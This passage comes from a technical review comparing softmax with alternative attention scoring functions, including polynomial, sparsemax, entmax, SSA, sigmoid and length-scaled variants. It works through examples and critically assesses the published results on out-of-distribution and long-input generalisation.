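"Power-Softmax: Towards Secure LLM Inference over Encrypted Data" replaces the exponential in softmax with a power so that a language model can run on encrypted text. The encryption allows a server to add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so the model must consist of polynomials, and a power is much easier to handle than an exponential. The largest model has 32 layers and 1.4 billion parameters, and the paper reports reasoning and in-context learning comparable to those of a standard transformer of the same size.

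Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves these weights unchanged. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 give 0.643, 0.286 and 0.071 with $p = 2$, and so do scores of 30, 20 and 10. SSA only approaches this behaviour as a limit. Zimerman and colleagues use the property to divide the scores by the largest absolute score first, which keeps the powers from becoming too large or too small for the computer's number format. But the head can't sharpen its attention by scaling up its query and key matrices.

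A plain power does not stop the 70 from dominating the 39 ones. Its score is 70 times that of each 1, so with $p = 2$ it gets 4,900 times the weight of each and 99% of the total, more than under softmax. SSA adds 1 before taking the power, which stops small scores from becoming negligible. An even power gives scores of −3 and 3 the same weight. If all the scores are zero, the denominator is zero, so Zimerman and colleagues add a small constant to it, such as 0.001. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* noted in 2016 that adding a constant to every score changes the output of the $p = 2$ version, then known as the spherical softmax.

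### Polynomial attention and the norm argument

Saratchandran, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Attention*, give up normalisation as well. Their main example of polynomial attention is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}^3}{\sqrt{L}}$$

The four example tokens get weights of 4, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Saratchandran and colleagues argue that softmax works well because it limits the size of the attention matrix, and that the weights don't have to be positive or have a fixed sum.

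They measure this size with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Under softmax, the weights in each row are non-negative and sum to one, so their squares add up to at most one. With $L$ rows, the norm is at most $\sqrt{L}$. By a similar argument, the norm of the derivatives is at most $2\sqrt{L}$, which prevents very large updates in training. A matrix of cubed scores has $L^2$ entries. If the inputs and parameters are independent random numbers, the typical size of an entry doesn't depend on $L$, so the norm grows in proportion to $L$. Dividing the matrix by $\sqrt{L}$ makes its norm grow in proportion to $\sqrt{L}$, the same rate as softmax's upper limit.

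Matching an upper limit on the norm doesn't guarantee matching the norm itself. *Graph Convolutions Enrich the Self-Attention in Transformers!* (2023) shows that the norm of a softmax matrix depends on how far its weights are from uniform. The norm is 1 when all the weights are equal and reaches $\sqrt{L}$ only when every query puts all its weight on one token, so for 256 tokens it can be anywhere from 1 to 16. The random-number assumption also holds only at the start of training, so Saratchandran and colleagues tried a version that learns the scale.

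The experiments do support the need for scaling. In a small vision transformer with 256 tokens, dividing the cubed scores by 16 brought the norm down to about softmax's level during training. Accuracy was 50.3% for softmax, 50.5% for the scaled cube and 45.3% for the plain cube. On four larger image classifiers, the fixed scale came within 0.1 points of softmax, and the learned scale matched softmax or beat it by up to 0.2 points. Leaving out the scale lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 3.6 points. An object detector didn't converge without the scale. On the five tasks of Long Range Arena, in a transformer that approximates the full attention matrix, average accuracy was 58.7% for softmax, 59.1% for the learned scale and 55.8% for no scale.

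These results show that normalisation isn't necessary for good accuracy on those tasks. They provide less evidence about focus, because most of the tests used images. The models also had at most 100 million parameters.

An outlier makes the output of a polynomial attention head enormous, whereas in softmax it makes the derivative vanish. In the prompt with the 70, the cubed score is 343, and dividing by $\sqrt{40}$ leaves a weight of 54. Small scores instead produce small gradients. At a score of 0.1, the slope of $s^3$ is only 0.03 and the slope of $s^5$ is 0.0005. Saratchandran and colleagues found that powers above 3 trained poorly because of such vanishing gradients.

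### Sparsemax and entmax

Sparsemax, introduced in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, treats the scores as a point in space and finds the nearest list of non-negative weights that sum to one. To compute these weights, one subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

$$a_j = \max(0,\ s_j - \tau)$$

The threshold $\tau$ makes the weights sum to one. For example, if three tokens have scores of 2, 1.5 and 0.5, keeping all three would give $\tau = (4 - 1)/3 = 1$ and a weight of −0.5 for the third token, so its weight is set to zero. With the first two tokens, $\tau = (3.5 - 1)/2 = 1.25$, and the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

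Entmax, from Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, is a family of functions between softmax and sparsemax. A parameter $\alpha > 1$ sets the shape:

$$a_j = \max\big(0,\ (\alpha - 1)\,s_j - \tau\big)^{1/(\alpha - 1)}$$

With $\alpha = 2$ this is sparsemax, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 it becomes softmax. With $\alpha = 1.5$, one halves the scores, subtracts the threshold and squares what remains. In the example, the halved scores are 1, 0.75 and 0.25, and the threshold is 0.181. The table shows the results.

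| Function | Score 2 | Score 1.5 | Score 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.122 |
| Entmax, $\alpha = 1.5$ | 0.671 | 0.324 | 0.005 |
| Sparsemax | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 |

If the third score falls to 0, entmax gives that token a weight of 0 as well, and the other two get 0.674 and 0.326. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) points out that sparsemax weights follow straight lines as the scores change, while other values of $\alpha$ produce curves.

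Each function in this family chooses the weights that maximise the average score plus an entropy, which is a bonus for spreading the weight. Softmax uses the Shannon entropy, $-\sum_j a_j \ln a_j$, whose slope is infinite at zero, so moving a tiny amount of weight to a token with zero weight always increases the total, however low the token's score. Sparsemax uses $\frac{1}{2}\sum_j a_j(1 - a_j)$, whose slope at zero is only ½, so a token with a low enough score gets zero weight.

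Finding the threshold takes more computation than exponentiating. For sparsemax, it involves sorting the scores and solving a linear equation. For $\alpha = 1.5$, Peters and colleagues found a similar exact method that solves a quadratic equation and runs almost as fast as softmax on a GPU. For other values of $\alpha$, they search for the threshold by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

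### How exact zeros change focus and saturation

Tokens with zero weight can't dilute the others, no matter how many there are. In the three-token example, adding a million tokens with scores below 1.25 wouldn't change the sparsemax weights. A token gets all the weight once its score exceeds every other score by at least $1/(\alpha - 1)$, which is 1 for sparsemax and 2 for $\alpha = 1.5$. To get 95% of the weight when 999 other tokens score 0, a token must score 0.95 under sparsemax, 1.94 under entmax with $\alpha = 1.5$, and 9.9 under softmax.

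If a token's score is 0.5 above every other token's, its sparsemax weight is at least 0.5 at any input length, because its weight is its score minus a threshold, and any other token that gets weight must also score above that threshold. Under softmax, a token with the same lead over 999 tied tokens gets a weight of 0.0016. The theorem that every weight shrinks like $1/L$ doesn't apply to sparsemax and entmax, because a token's value before normalisation depends on a threshold set by all the scores. Both can still spread weight thinly when many tokens are nearly tied.

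The same steepness makes saturation on outliers worse. The 70 scores 6.9 higher than the ones, so both functions give it a weight of exactly 1. The gradient through the scores is then zero, so further training on that prompt can't change the weight through them. Softmax still leaves a small gradient when it saturates.

The derivatives also differ before that point. If $k$ tokens have non-zero weight under sparsemax, the derivative of each of those weights with respect to its own score is $1 - 1/k$, regardless of the weight's size. For two tokens with weights of 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.5 under sparsemax and 0.0099 under softmax. Peters and colleagues note that weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same sparsemax derivatives, so the gradient does not depend on how close the head is to dropping a token. Under entmax with $\alpha = 1.5$, the derivative is 0.09 for weights of 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.35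 for equal weights.

When a head cuts a token, the derivative with respect to that token's score is exactly zero. This is harmless if the token is irrelevant, but if the head has wrongly cut a relevant token, the error on that input doesn't push its score up. The score can still change, because all tokens share the same query and key matrices, and similar tokens may get some weight in other inputs or from other queries. ReLU has the same problem with negative scores, and it can cut every token, whereas normalisation always leaves at least one token active in a sparsemax or entmax head.

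The drawback of that guarantee is that a head with nothing useful to add still needs an attention sink. How well the sink works depends on the weighting function. If the sink scores 10 and 999 other tokens each score 0, the other tokens together keep 4% of the weight under softmax, 89% under SSA with $b = 1$ and $p = 2$, and none under sparsemax or entmax. An SSA head would therefore need a much higher score for the sink, or negative scores for the other tokens, to put nearly all its weight on the sink.

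In early tests, sparse attention made little difference to accuracy. Sparsemax performed about as well as softmax in the sentence-pair test of *From Softmax to Sparsemax*. Peters and colleagues trained recurrent networks with attention to inflect words, such as turning "draw" into "drawn", and changed the function in both the attention and the output layer. With a softmax output layer and the larger training set, average accuracy was 93.2% for softmax attention, 92.3% for entmax with $\alpha = 1.5$ and 91.0% for sparsemax. With less training data, both sparse functions (83.2% and 83.1%) were slightly better than softmax (82.6%). Using entmax with $\alpha = 1.5$ in the output layer raised accuracy on the larger set to between 94.1% and 94.4% for all three kinds of attention, so most of the improvement came from the output layer.

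## Tests on data unlike the training data

SSA's designers began work on it after seeing that one unusually large number in a prompt could spoil a small transformer's answer. Naim and colleagues ran the same test on softmax and thirteen alternatives, and none of the thirteen beat softmax on data unlike the training data. SSA did, according to their graphs, but they published fewer numbers for it than for the other thirteen.

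### Two tasks with numbers

In the first task, the model reads a list of numbers and judges, after each one, whether every number so far is positive. For the list 3, 1, −2, 5, the correct answers are true, true, false and false. In a second version of this task, it judges whether at least one number so far is positive. In the other task, the model sees example inputs and outputs of a linear function $f(x) = ax + b$ and predicts the output for a new input.

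Naim and colleagues trained their models from scratch, drawing all numbers and coefficients from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about 95% of these values lay between −2 and 2. The main model had 22.5 million parameters and 12 layers with 8 heads each. It trained for 500,000 steps, with 64 new prompts per step. For the tests, the researchers raised the standard deviation σ of the numbers or of the coefficients.

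A low error rate on the "every" task may be misleading. If the lists are plain random draws, the chance that ten numbers are all positive is 1 in 1,024, whatever σ is, so a model that always answered "false" would rarely be wrong on a long list.

### One extreme number

When a list contained the number 70, the softmax model put virtually all its attention on it, leaving almost none for the numbers that determined the correct answer, and classified the list as positive. The 70 came last in the list, so it also supplied the query. In the earlier example with an ordinary query, a 70 scored 7 and each of 39 ones scored 0.1. If the query is 70 times as large, these scores become 490 and 7, and softmax gives the 70 nearly all the weight. SSA with $b = 1$ would still give the 70 a weight of 0.99 with $p = 2$ and 0.61 with $p = 1$. SSA can therefore help here only if some heads learn low exponents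 or the scores are less extreme than the example assumes.

Naim and colleagues measured how much performance on the line-fitting task worsened when only the first input was extreme. The table shows the softmax model's mean squared error as the spread of that input grows.

| σ of the first input | 1 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.00006 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.21 | 1.87 | 2.02 | 2.20 |

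Always answering zero would give a mean squared error of 2 on the ordinary inputs, because $ax + b$ has a variance of 2. So from σ = 80 on, the model does slightly worse than if it ignored the prompt and answered zero. The prompt still determines the rule when it includes the extreme pair, since any two different points determine a line. A distant point fixes the slope especially well, because at $x = 100$ the ratio $f(x)/x$ equals $a + b/100$, which is close to $a$.

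In one example the rule was $f(x) = x$ and the inputs were 100, −1.09, 0.78, 0.26 and 0.42. The model predicted −1.21, −0.28, 2.15, 0.96 and 0.65. No model could have predicted the first answer without any examples, but the other four should have been easy after one or two pairs. The errors shrank as ordinary pairs accumulated, from 1.37 on the third number to 0.23 on the last, so the model was using some of the context.

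Only softmax has published numbers for this test. This is a serious gap, because it is the test that comes closest to isolating saturation.

### Is softmax to blame?

Naim and colleagues traced the fault to attention by removing parts of the network. Models without feed-forward layers learned the tasks and failed in the same way as full transformers. Models with only feed-forward layers learned nothing, which is unsurprising, since they can't move information between tokens. The full model also classified the sign of a single number perfectly at every σ from 1 to 29, with 64 prompts at each, so it could read large numbers alone in a prompt.

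These checks point to attention, but not specifically to its scoring function. The small models represent larger numbers with longer vectors. A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters uses softmax but receives numbers as text. After fine-tuning on lists from the same narrow distribution as the small models' training data, it coped with large numbers on the "every" task. The way the small models represent numbers therefore seems to be a large part of the problem. Naim and colleagues also note, among their limitations, that attention tends to treat tokens with larger vectors as more relevant.

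A large number also leads to a large score less directly than their derivation suggests, because the derivation leaves out a normalisation step. Standard GPT-2 models, the family they used, normalise each token's vector before computing queries and keys, which removes much of the difference in length between vectors. The attention weights show that the head saturated, but not why its scores were so far apart.

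### Thirteen alternatives on steeper lines

The broader comparison keeps the usual spread of inputs but draws the coefficients $a$ and $b$ from a distribution with a larger σ, so the lines are steeper and the answers larger. The table gives the mean squared error for most of the models, all of which have 12 layers and 8 heads except Llama. The last row gives the error from always answering zero, which is $2\sigma^2$ if σ is the standard deviation.

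| Model | σ = 1 | σ = 3 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.00008 | 0.006 | 1.62 | 45.35 |
| Half softmax heads, half averaging | 0.00007 | 0.30 | 2.91 | 60.03 |
| Tanh, averaging, ReLU and square, two heads each | 0.00005 | 0.34 | 3.18 | 70.33 |
| Softmax with learned temperature | 0.00007 | 0.33 | 3.21 | 78.02 |
| Sparsemax | 0.0002 | 0.28 | 3.07 | 78.16 |
| Linear attention | 0.0001 | 0.30 | 3.84 | 79.06 |
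| Self-Adjust Softmax | 0.00006 | 0.37 | 3.83 | 80.31 |
| Entmax | 0.0001 | 0.27 | 2.78 | 81.74 |
| cosFormer | 0.0002 | 0.43 | 5.10 | 91.02 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 0.002 | 3.16 | 18.21 | 48.02 |
| Always answering zero | 2 | 18 | 50 | 200 |

Several alternatives, including the model with no softmax heads, matched or slightly beat softmax on data like the training data. From σ = 2 upward, softmax had the lowest error of the models listed. At σ = 10, its error was 23% of the error from always answering zero, compared with 30% for the half-averaging model and 46% for cosFormer. Some of what each of these models had learned still carried over to the steeper lines.

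This comparison doesn't reliably rank the scoring functions, because errors differ widely even between models that can compute the same functions. Dividing the scores by a fixed temperature of 20, for example, doesn't change what a model can compute, because a query matrix 20 times as large cancels it exactly. Yet at σ = 3 the models with fixed temperatures had errors between 0.26 and 0.81, while ordinary softmax had 0.006. The learned-temperature model had 0.33, although it could have set its temperature to 1. Every alternative trained from scratch falls within the same range, at more than 40 times softmax's error. Something other than the set of functions each model can represent must explain this gap, such as a different starting point, learning speed or training run. The comparison also gives only one number per model, with no spread across runs.

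Tanh, ReLU and uniform averaging also appear only in mixtures. We can't tell which function in a mixture of four caused its error of 70.33, or whether one would have done better alone. The half-averaging model came closest to softmax among the small alternatives, but half of its heads used softmax.

Another reason to doubt that steeper lines test saturation is that no single token is an outlier. At σ = 10, a typical answer is about 14, compared with 1.4 in training, so many of the numbers in the prompt grow together. A standard GPT-2 model also normalises its final vector before reading off the answer, which limits how large a number it can output, whichever scoring function it uses. This limit may account for some of the error that all the small models share.

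Llama's error, as a percentage of the error from always answering zero, fell from 43% at σ = 4 to 24% at σ = 10, while the small models' relative errors rose steadily. Llama had no special training on lines with small coefficients, so steep lines were not particularly unusual for it. It was much less accurate than the small models on lines like those they were trained on.

### SSA on the number tasks

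Naim and colleagues report that SSA kept errors lower than softmax on the "every" and "some" tasks over a wider range of σ, up to 30, and beat all the alternatives on steeper lines. They show this in heatmaps and curves, but the table of exact errors has no row for SSA, so we can't compare its exact error at σ = 10 with softmax's 45.35. SSA also has no published number on the test with one extreme first input.

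SSA still performed poorly when both the inputs and the coefficients were far from the training distribution. This is consistent with its formula, which still gives nearly all the weight to a sufficiently large score.

The published evidence for SSA appears to come only from the team that designed it. The paper has had two titles, *Scaled Signed Averaging Improves In-Context and Early Learning Benchmark Performance* and *SSA: Improving Performance With a Better Scoring Function*, which shouldn't be counted as two confirmations. A replication that used several training runs and tested SSA alongside the other methods would settle much of the uncertainty. It would take little compute, since each of the small models took about four hours to train, according to the paper.

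### SSA on language

SSA may also help with ordinary text. Naim and colleagues trained two language models with 114 million parameters on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, changing only the scoring function. Perplexity on FineWeb was 21.86 with softmax and 19.73 with SSA. On Wikipedia, which was not in the training data, it was 24.58 with softmax and 22.07 with SSA. Perplexity was about 10% lower with SSA on both, so SSA seems to have improved the model in general, with no extra benefit on unfamiliar text.

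The benchmark results look more dramatic, but the softmax baseline is suspicious.

| Benchmark | Softmax | SSA | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-easy, school science questions | 29.3% | 53.9% | Guessing: about 25% |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a text continues | 25.5% | 32.8% | Guessing: 25% |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 37.8% | 56.2% | Always "yes": about 62% |
| ARC-challenge, harder science questions | 24.0% | 27.1% | Guessing: about 25% |
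| COPA, choosing a cause or effect | 59.0% | 64.0% | Guessing: 50% |
| Winogrande, resolving pronouns | 49.7% | 51.8% | Guessing: 50% |

The softmax model did no better than guessing on HellaSwag, although its perplexity shows that it had learned a good deal about which words follow which. Its BoolQ score of 37.8% is what a model would get by answering "no" to every question. SSA scored much higher, but still below what a model would get by always answering "yes". A 10% difference in perplexity seems too small to explain a gap of 25 points on ARC-easy. There may have been a problem in the softmax model's training or in the evaluation software, and until someone rules this out, the perplexities are the better evidence.

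Both models were also at an early stage of training. The paper gives a budget of 10 billion tokens, but 22,000 steps of about 131,000 tokens come to only 2.9 billion. The learning rate was set to decline over the full budget, so it would still have been above 80% of its peak. SSA's lower loss at this point may mean that it learns faster at first, and the two loss curves could converge later.

A third experiment used BabyBERTa, a small model trained to fill in missing words in speech addressed to children. On twelve tests of grammar, SSA with a fixed exponent of 1.5 beat softmax on eleven and raised the average from 69.7% to 74.2%. With an exponent of 2, it beat softmax on eight and averaged 71.4%. On questions such as "which one did she see?", where a word at the front belongs to a later gap, an exponent of 1.5 scored 83.3%, softmax 79.2% and an exponent of 2 only 68.3%. The best exponent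 apparently depends on what the attention head has to find, but the scores vary enough that some of the differences may be chance.

### Mixing softmax and sigmoid heads

Kang, Thukral and Kim (2026) report a larger set of controlled runs in *Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias*. They trained GPT-2-style models with 124 million parameters and 12 heads per layer, of which 0, 3, 6, 9 or all 12 used sigmoid scoring and the rest used softmax. The sigmoid heads had a bias of $-\ln t$, where $t$ is the number of tokens the query can attend to. They trained each mixture with five random seeds, and for each seed the five mixtures had the same starting weights and data order.

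All the models trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Kang and colleagues then measured perplexity on 15 other kinds of text without further training. This table gives the averages over the five runs for some of these kinds of text.

| Text | Softmax | Half and half | Sigmoid | Sigmoid relative to softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText (same as training) | 21.26 | 21.37 | 21.79 | +2% |
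| Tweets | 133.65 | 140.10 | 152.92 | +14% |
| Penn Treebank | 103.13 | 99.05 | 113.09 | +10% |
| Film reviews | 82.82 | 83.72 | 88.93 | +7% |
| News articles | 24.47 | 24.75 | 24.81 | +1% |
| Novels | 37.52 | 37.33 | 36.98 | −1% |
| Wikipedia | 44.68 | 43.95 | 41.25 | −8% |
| Mathematical word problems | 28.18 | 27.57 | 23.42 | −17% |
| Python code | 14.40 | 13.77 | 11.67 | −19% |
| PubMed papers | 64.29 | 60.51 | 47.24 | −27% |
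| arXiv papers | 104.98 | 99.50 | 76.86 | −27% |

The choice of weighting function changes perplexity by 2% on text like the training data, but by as much as 27%, up or down, on unfamiliar text. The difference on arXiv papers is much larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points for both pure models. The result for tweets is noisier because the sigmoid runs varied by 12 points.

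Mixing softmax and sigmoid heads gives some protection against the worst results. One of the two pure models had the highest perplexity on 13 of the 15 kinds of text, and the model with three sigmoid heads was never the worst. That model also matched softmax on the training distribution, with a perplexity of 21.26. But it captured little of the sigmoid model's advantage, and its perplexity on arXiv papers was 100.84. Even with nine sigmoid heads, the arXiv figure was 92.44, and it varied widely between runs. Most of the improvement came only when the last softmax heads were removed.

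### Does the type of document explain the difference?

Kang and colleagues propose that softmax suits short, informal texts, in which a few tokens carry most of the relevant information, while sigmoid suits long, technical documents, in which it is more spread out. For example, a step in a proof may depend on several earlier results. As evidence, they give a statistical summary in which a single axis, running from softmax-leaning to sigmoid-leaning texts, accounts for 78.3% of the variation in the results.

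The axis summarises only the perplexities. If perplexity on most kinds of text steadily rises or steadily falls as sigmoid heads replace softmax heads, one axis will capture most of the variation, whatever the reason. Testing the explanation therefore requires examining the documents themselves.

Some datasets fit this pattern badly. The news articles, from CNN and the Daily Mail, are long and edited, yet softmax was slightly better on them. Results also favoured softmax on Penn Treebank, which is formal newspaper text. The mathematical word problems are short exercises for schoolchildren, yet sigmoid was 17% better on them. Kang and colleagues name two other exceptions. On a set of conversations about feelings, an even mixture did best and pure softmax did worst. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from distant context, pure sigmoid did best, but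 by less than 1%.

The length of the original documents may not affect the length of the model's inputs, because the evaluation cuts text into blocks. If it joins short texts first, as is common, a block of tweets is as long as a block from a scientific paper.

The attention weights also don't clearly support the idea that sigmoid helps on long documents by spreading attention widely. Sigmoid heads instead became more selective as their number rose. The entropy of their weights fell by 0.05, then 0.11, then 0.36 at the final step to a pure sigmoid model. That final step also brought the largest gains on arXiv and PubMed papers. However, the entropies are averages over all 15 kinds of text, so the heads may have behaved differently on scientific papers.

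Format is another possible explanation. The arXiv and PubMed collections replace formulas and citations with placeholders that recur throughout a document, and code and the Wikipedia collection have their own unusual conventions. A model that quickly learns an unusual format from context would do better on all of these. Rerunning the tests on cleaned text, or on long and short documents of the same kind, would separate the two explanations.

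### Linear attention when the rule or the inputs change

The experiments leave open which kinds of shift a given scoring function should handle, but there is an exact theoretical answer for a simple linear model. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) studied a single layer with no feature map that uses the plain score as the weight and divides by the number of examples rather than by the total. They proved that training from a suitable random start finds the best such layer for predicting linear rules from examples.

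The one-dimensional case shows what that layer does. Suppose the rule is $y = wx$ and the prompt gives $N$ examples. The layer's prediction for a new input $x_q$ is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{c}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (x_i x_q)\, y_i = c\, w\, x_q \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i^2$$

where $c$ is a number learned in training. If the training inputs have variance 1 and the prompts are long, the average of $x_i^2$ is close to 1, so $c$ ends up close to 1 and the prediction is right.

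If only $w$ is ten times larger than in training, the prediction is correctly ten times larger. The prediction also scales correctly if only the new input $x_q$ is larger. But if only the examples are spread twice as widely, the average of $x_i^2$ is 4, and the prediction is four times too large. A single example with $x_i = 70$ among 39 of ordinary size raises the average to about 123 and makes the prediction too large by the same factor, even though linear attention has no exponential to saturate.

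Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line, avoids this by dividing by the sum of $x_i^2$ in the prompt itself. A single linear layer has only the fixed factor $c$. Zhang and colleagues also trained it on prompts whose inputs had different spreads, and proved that it still fails. Suppose the inputs have a variance of 1 in half the prompts and 4 in the other half. No single $c$ suits both groups. Squared error is lowest at $c = 0.26$, which gives slopes that are 74% too small in the first group and 5% too large in the second.

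Larger softmax transformers were more robust to changes in the spread of the inputs, especially after training on varied spreads. They also have many layers and feed-forward networks, so the comparison doesn't show that softmax made them more robust.

The theory and the experiments of Naim and colleagues seem to conflict on linear attention. In theory, steeper lines are harmless, yet their linear model had an error of 79.06 at σ = 10. That model had 12 layers, and in a GPT-2-style network the normalisation between layers means that the prediction is no longer proportional to the line's slope. Components outside the attention layer can therefore cause failures that the scoring function would not. The theory does predict problems when the inputs change, but there are no published results for their linear model in that case.

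Even a change in the rule can hurt performance if training covers too few rules. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) studies a simplified version of the same linear layer, trained on a limited number of distinct rules. In this setting, how well the layer generalises depends on how closely the training rules align with the test rules.

*Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) proves a more optimistic result, that linear transformers can generalise robustly under distribution shift. The proof constructs a suitable network, whereas Zhang's analysis concerns the one that training finds. It also limits the shift by restricting moments of the likelihood ratio, which is an input's probability in testing divided by its probability in training. Such conditions can be strict, because for normally distributed inputs the second moment becomes infinite once the test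 inputs have twice the variance of the training inputs. The number tasks exceed this limit at σ = 2, where the variance is four times as large.

Changing softmax's temperature after training can correct for some shifts. If all the numbers in a prompt are ten times larger, and the first layer's queries and keys each grow tenfold as a result, dividing that layer's scores by 100 restores the original weights. Naim and colleagues instead trained their models with fixed temperatures, so the query and key matrices could compensate for them. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) derives the best temperature for a given shift, using an approximation to softmax that isolates the effect of temperature. Because one temperature applies to every token in a head, adjusting it works better for a uniform change of scale than for a single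 outlier.

### Softmax on unfamiliar directions

Unfamiliar inputs can also make softmax spread its weights too evenly. In *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse one softmax layer trained on $K$ perpendicular unit vectors. Each prompt pairs these vectors with answers from a linear rule and ends with one of the vectors as a query. The layer learns to copy the answer from examples whose vector matches the query. In testing, a new set of perpendicular vectors replaces the old one.

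The layer's success depends on scoring examples that match the query differently from examples that don't. Training widens this difference, but only along the directions in which the training vectors point. If the new vectors lie entirely outside those directions, every score is zero, the weights are uniform, and the layer does no better than random guessing.

Between these extremes, the lead of the matching examples shrinks as the overlap shrinks. The results below use the formulas of Deng and colleagues with $K = 10$ and a total training error of 0.01, assuming that every new vector has the same fraction of its squared length along its own training vector. The last column applies SSA with $b = 1$ and $p = 2$ to the same scores.

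| Overlap with the training vectors | Softmax weight on matching examples | Error relative to answering zero | SSA weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.87 | 2% | 0.83 |
| Half | 0.46 | 33% | 0.56 |
| None | 0.10 | 90% | 0.10 |

SSA loses less at half overlap because this version is steeper than the exponential at low scores. But once the scores are equal, no scoring function can recover the difference. Scores can be equal even when the test vectors span the same space as the training vectors. If a test vector is an equal mix of all the training vectors, its score with itself and with every other test vector is zero, so attention again returns a uniform average for its query.

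Fine-tuning on the new vectors fixes this, but Deng and colleagues found that it can make the model either better or worse on the old ones. The scores of matching old vectors keep rising, which helps, while the scores of mismatched ones may rise or fall depending on how the old and new sets are related.

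## Tests on inputs longer than in training

The dispersion lemma shows that softmax weights must eventually spread thinly across tokens as the input grows, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a trained model loses or which scoring function loses least. Researchers have measured these losses for several methods. Some replace softmax, while others keep it and change the scale of the scores with input length.

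### Finding the largest item in a set

Veličković and colleagues trained a small model with one attention head on sets of at most 16 items. The model had to find the item with the highest value and report another of its features. On sets of 16, the head put nearly all its weight on that item. As the researchers kept doubling the size of the set, the weights approached an even split. The table gives the accuracy, averaged over ten training runs.

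| Items | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 98.6% | 94.3% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 22.6% | 12.4% |
| Softmax with adaptive temperature | 98.6% | 94.5% | 82.1% | 57.7% | 24.9% | 14.0% |

The items form a set with no order, so position encoding can't explain the decline. But dispersion may not be the only cause, because larger sets also make the task harder. If the values are drawn uniformly at random from a fixed range, the average gap between the largest two is 1/17 of the range for 16 items and 1/4,097 for 4,096. In a large set, the head therefore has to separate nearly equal values as well as avoid dispersion.

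Adaptive temperature sharpens the weights after training, without changing the model's parameters. The head first computes ordinary softmax weights and their entropy $H$, which is higher when the weights are more even. It then computes softmax again with the temperature

$$\theta = \frac{1}{-1.791 + 4.917H - 2.3H^2 + 0.481H^3 - 0.037H^4}$$

but never uses a temperature above 1. An entropy of 2, for instance, corresponds to an even split among about seven items. It gives a temperature of 0.48, which roughly doubles the scores. To fit the formula, Veličković and colleagues collected inputs on which the largest item did not get the highest score, and found the temperature that gave that item the most weight. A temperature of zero would give it no weight at all on such inputs.

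The gain was statistically significant from 64 items upward but never exceeded 4 percentage points. One reason may be that the formula stops working when attention is very diffuse. The published coefficients give a temperature above 1 once the entropy exceeds about 5.9, so a head that spreads its weight evenly over 400 items gets no correction.

The same formula did not work when Veličković and colleagues added it to an already trained Gemma 2B model for CLRS-Text, a set of thirty algorithmic tasks written as text. A number in these tasks often spans several tokens, so a head shouldn't always focus on one. When they also used adaptive temperature during fine-tuning, accuracy improved on nearly all thirty tasks. They call the method ad hoc and note that their theorem still applies to it.

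### Multiplying the scores by the logarithm of the length

Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, keeps softmax but multiplies the scores by the logarithm of the number of tokens:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{(c \ln L)\, s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{(c \ln L)\, s_{il}}} = \frac{L^{c\, s_{ij}}}{\sum_l L^{c\, s_{il}}}$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens the query can attend to, and each head learns its own $c$. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) traces the factor $\ln L$ to a 2022 paper by Chiang and Cholak, which predates the name, and notes that the Qwen language models have used the factor.

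Multiplying the logits by $c \ln L$ offsets dispersion because the lead that a token needs under softmax also grows like $\ln L$. A token that trails the top one by $\Delta$ before this scaling gets $L^{-c\Delta}$ times its weight. If all $L - 1$ rivals trail by $\Delta$, their combined weight is about $L^{1 - c\Delta}$ times the top token's. This ratio grows with $L$ if $\Delta$ is below $1/c$ and shrinks if it is above, so a fixed lead above $1/c$ is enough at any length. The dispersion lemma doesn't apply because it assumes a constant temperature.

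The table shows the top token's weight for $c = 0.43$, where the boundary is a lead of 2.3.

| Tokens | Lead of 5, softmax | Lead of 5, Scalable-Softmax | Lead of 2, softmax | Lead of 2, Scalable-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 4,000 | 0.036 | 0.9999 | 0.002 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 1.0000 | 0.000007 | 0.13 |

Scalable-Softmax does not prevent saturation, and its larger multiplier can make saturation worse. In the earlier prompt with one 70 among 39 ones, it raises the 70's weight from 0.96 to 0.9993 when $c = 0.43$.

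Nakanishi chose the logarithm after an experiment in which a model with 162 million parameters learned a separate multiplier for every length from 1 to 1,024. All heads shared these multipliers, but each head had its own scale and offset. The learned values closely followed a logarithmic curve. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with separate multipliers for each head. The heads then learned very different curves, and a logarithm fitted many of them badly. Even a more flexible formula, with an exponent on the logarithm, explained only 17% of the variation.

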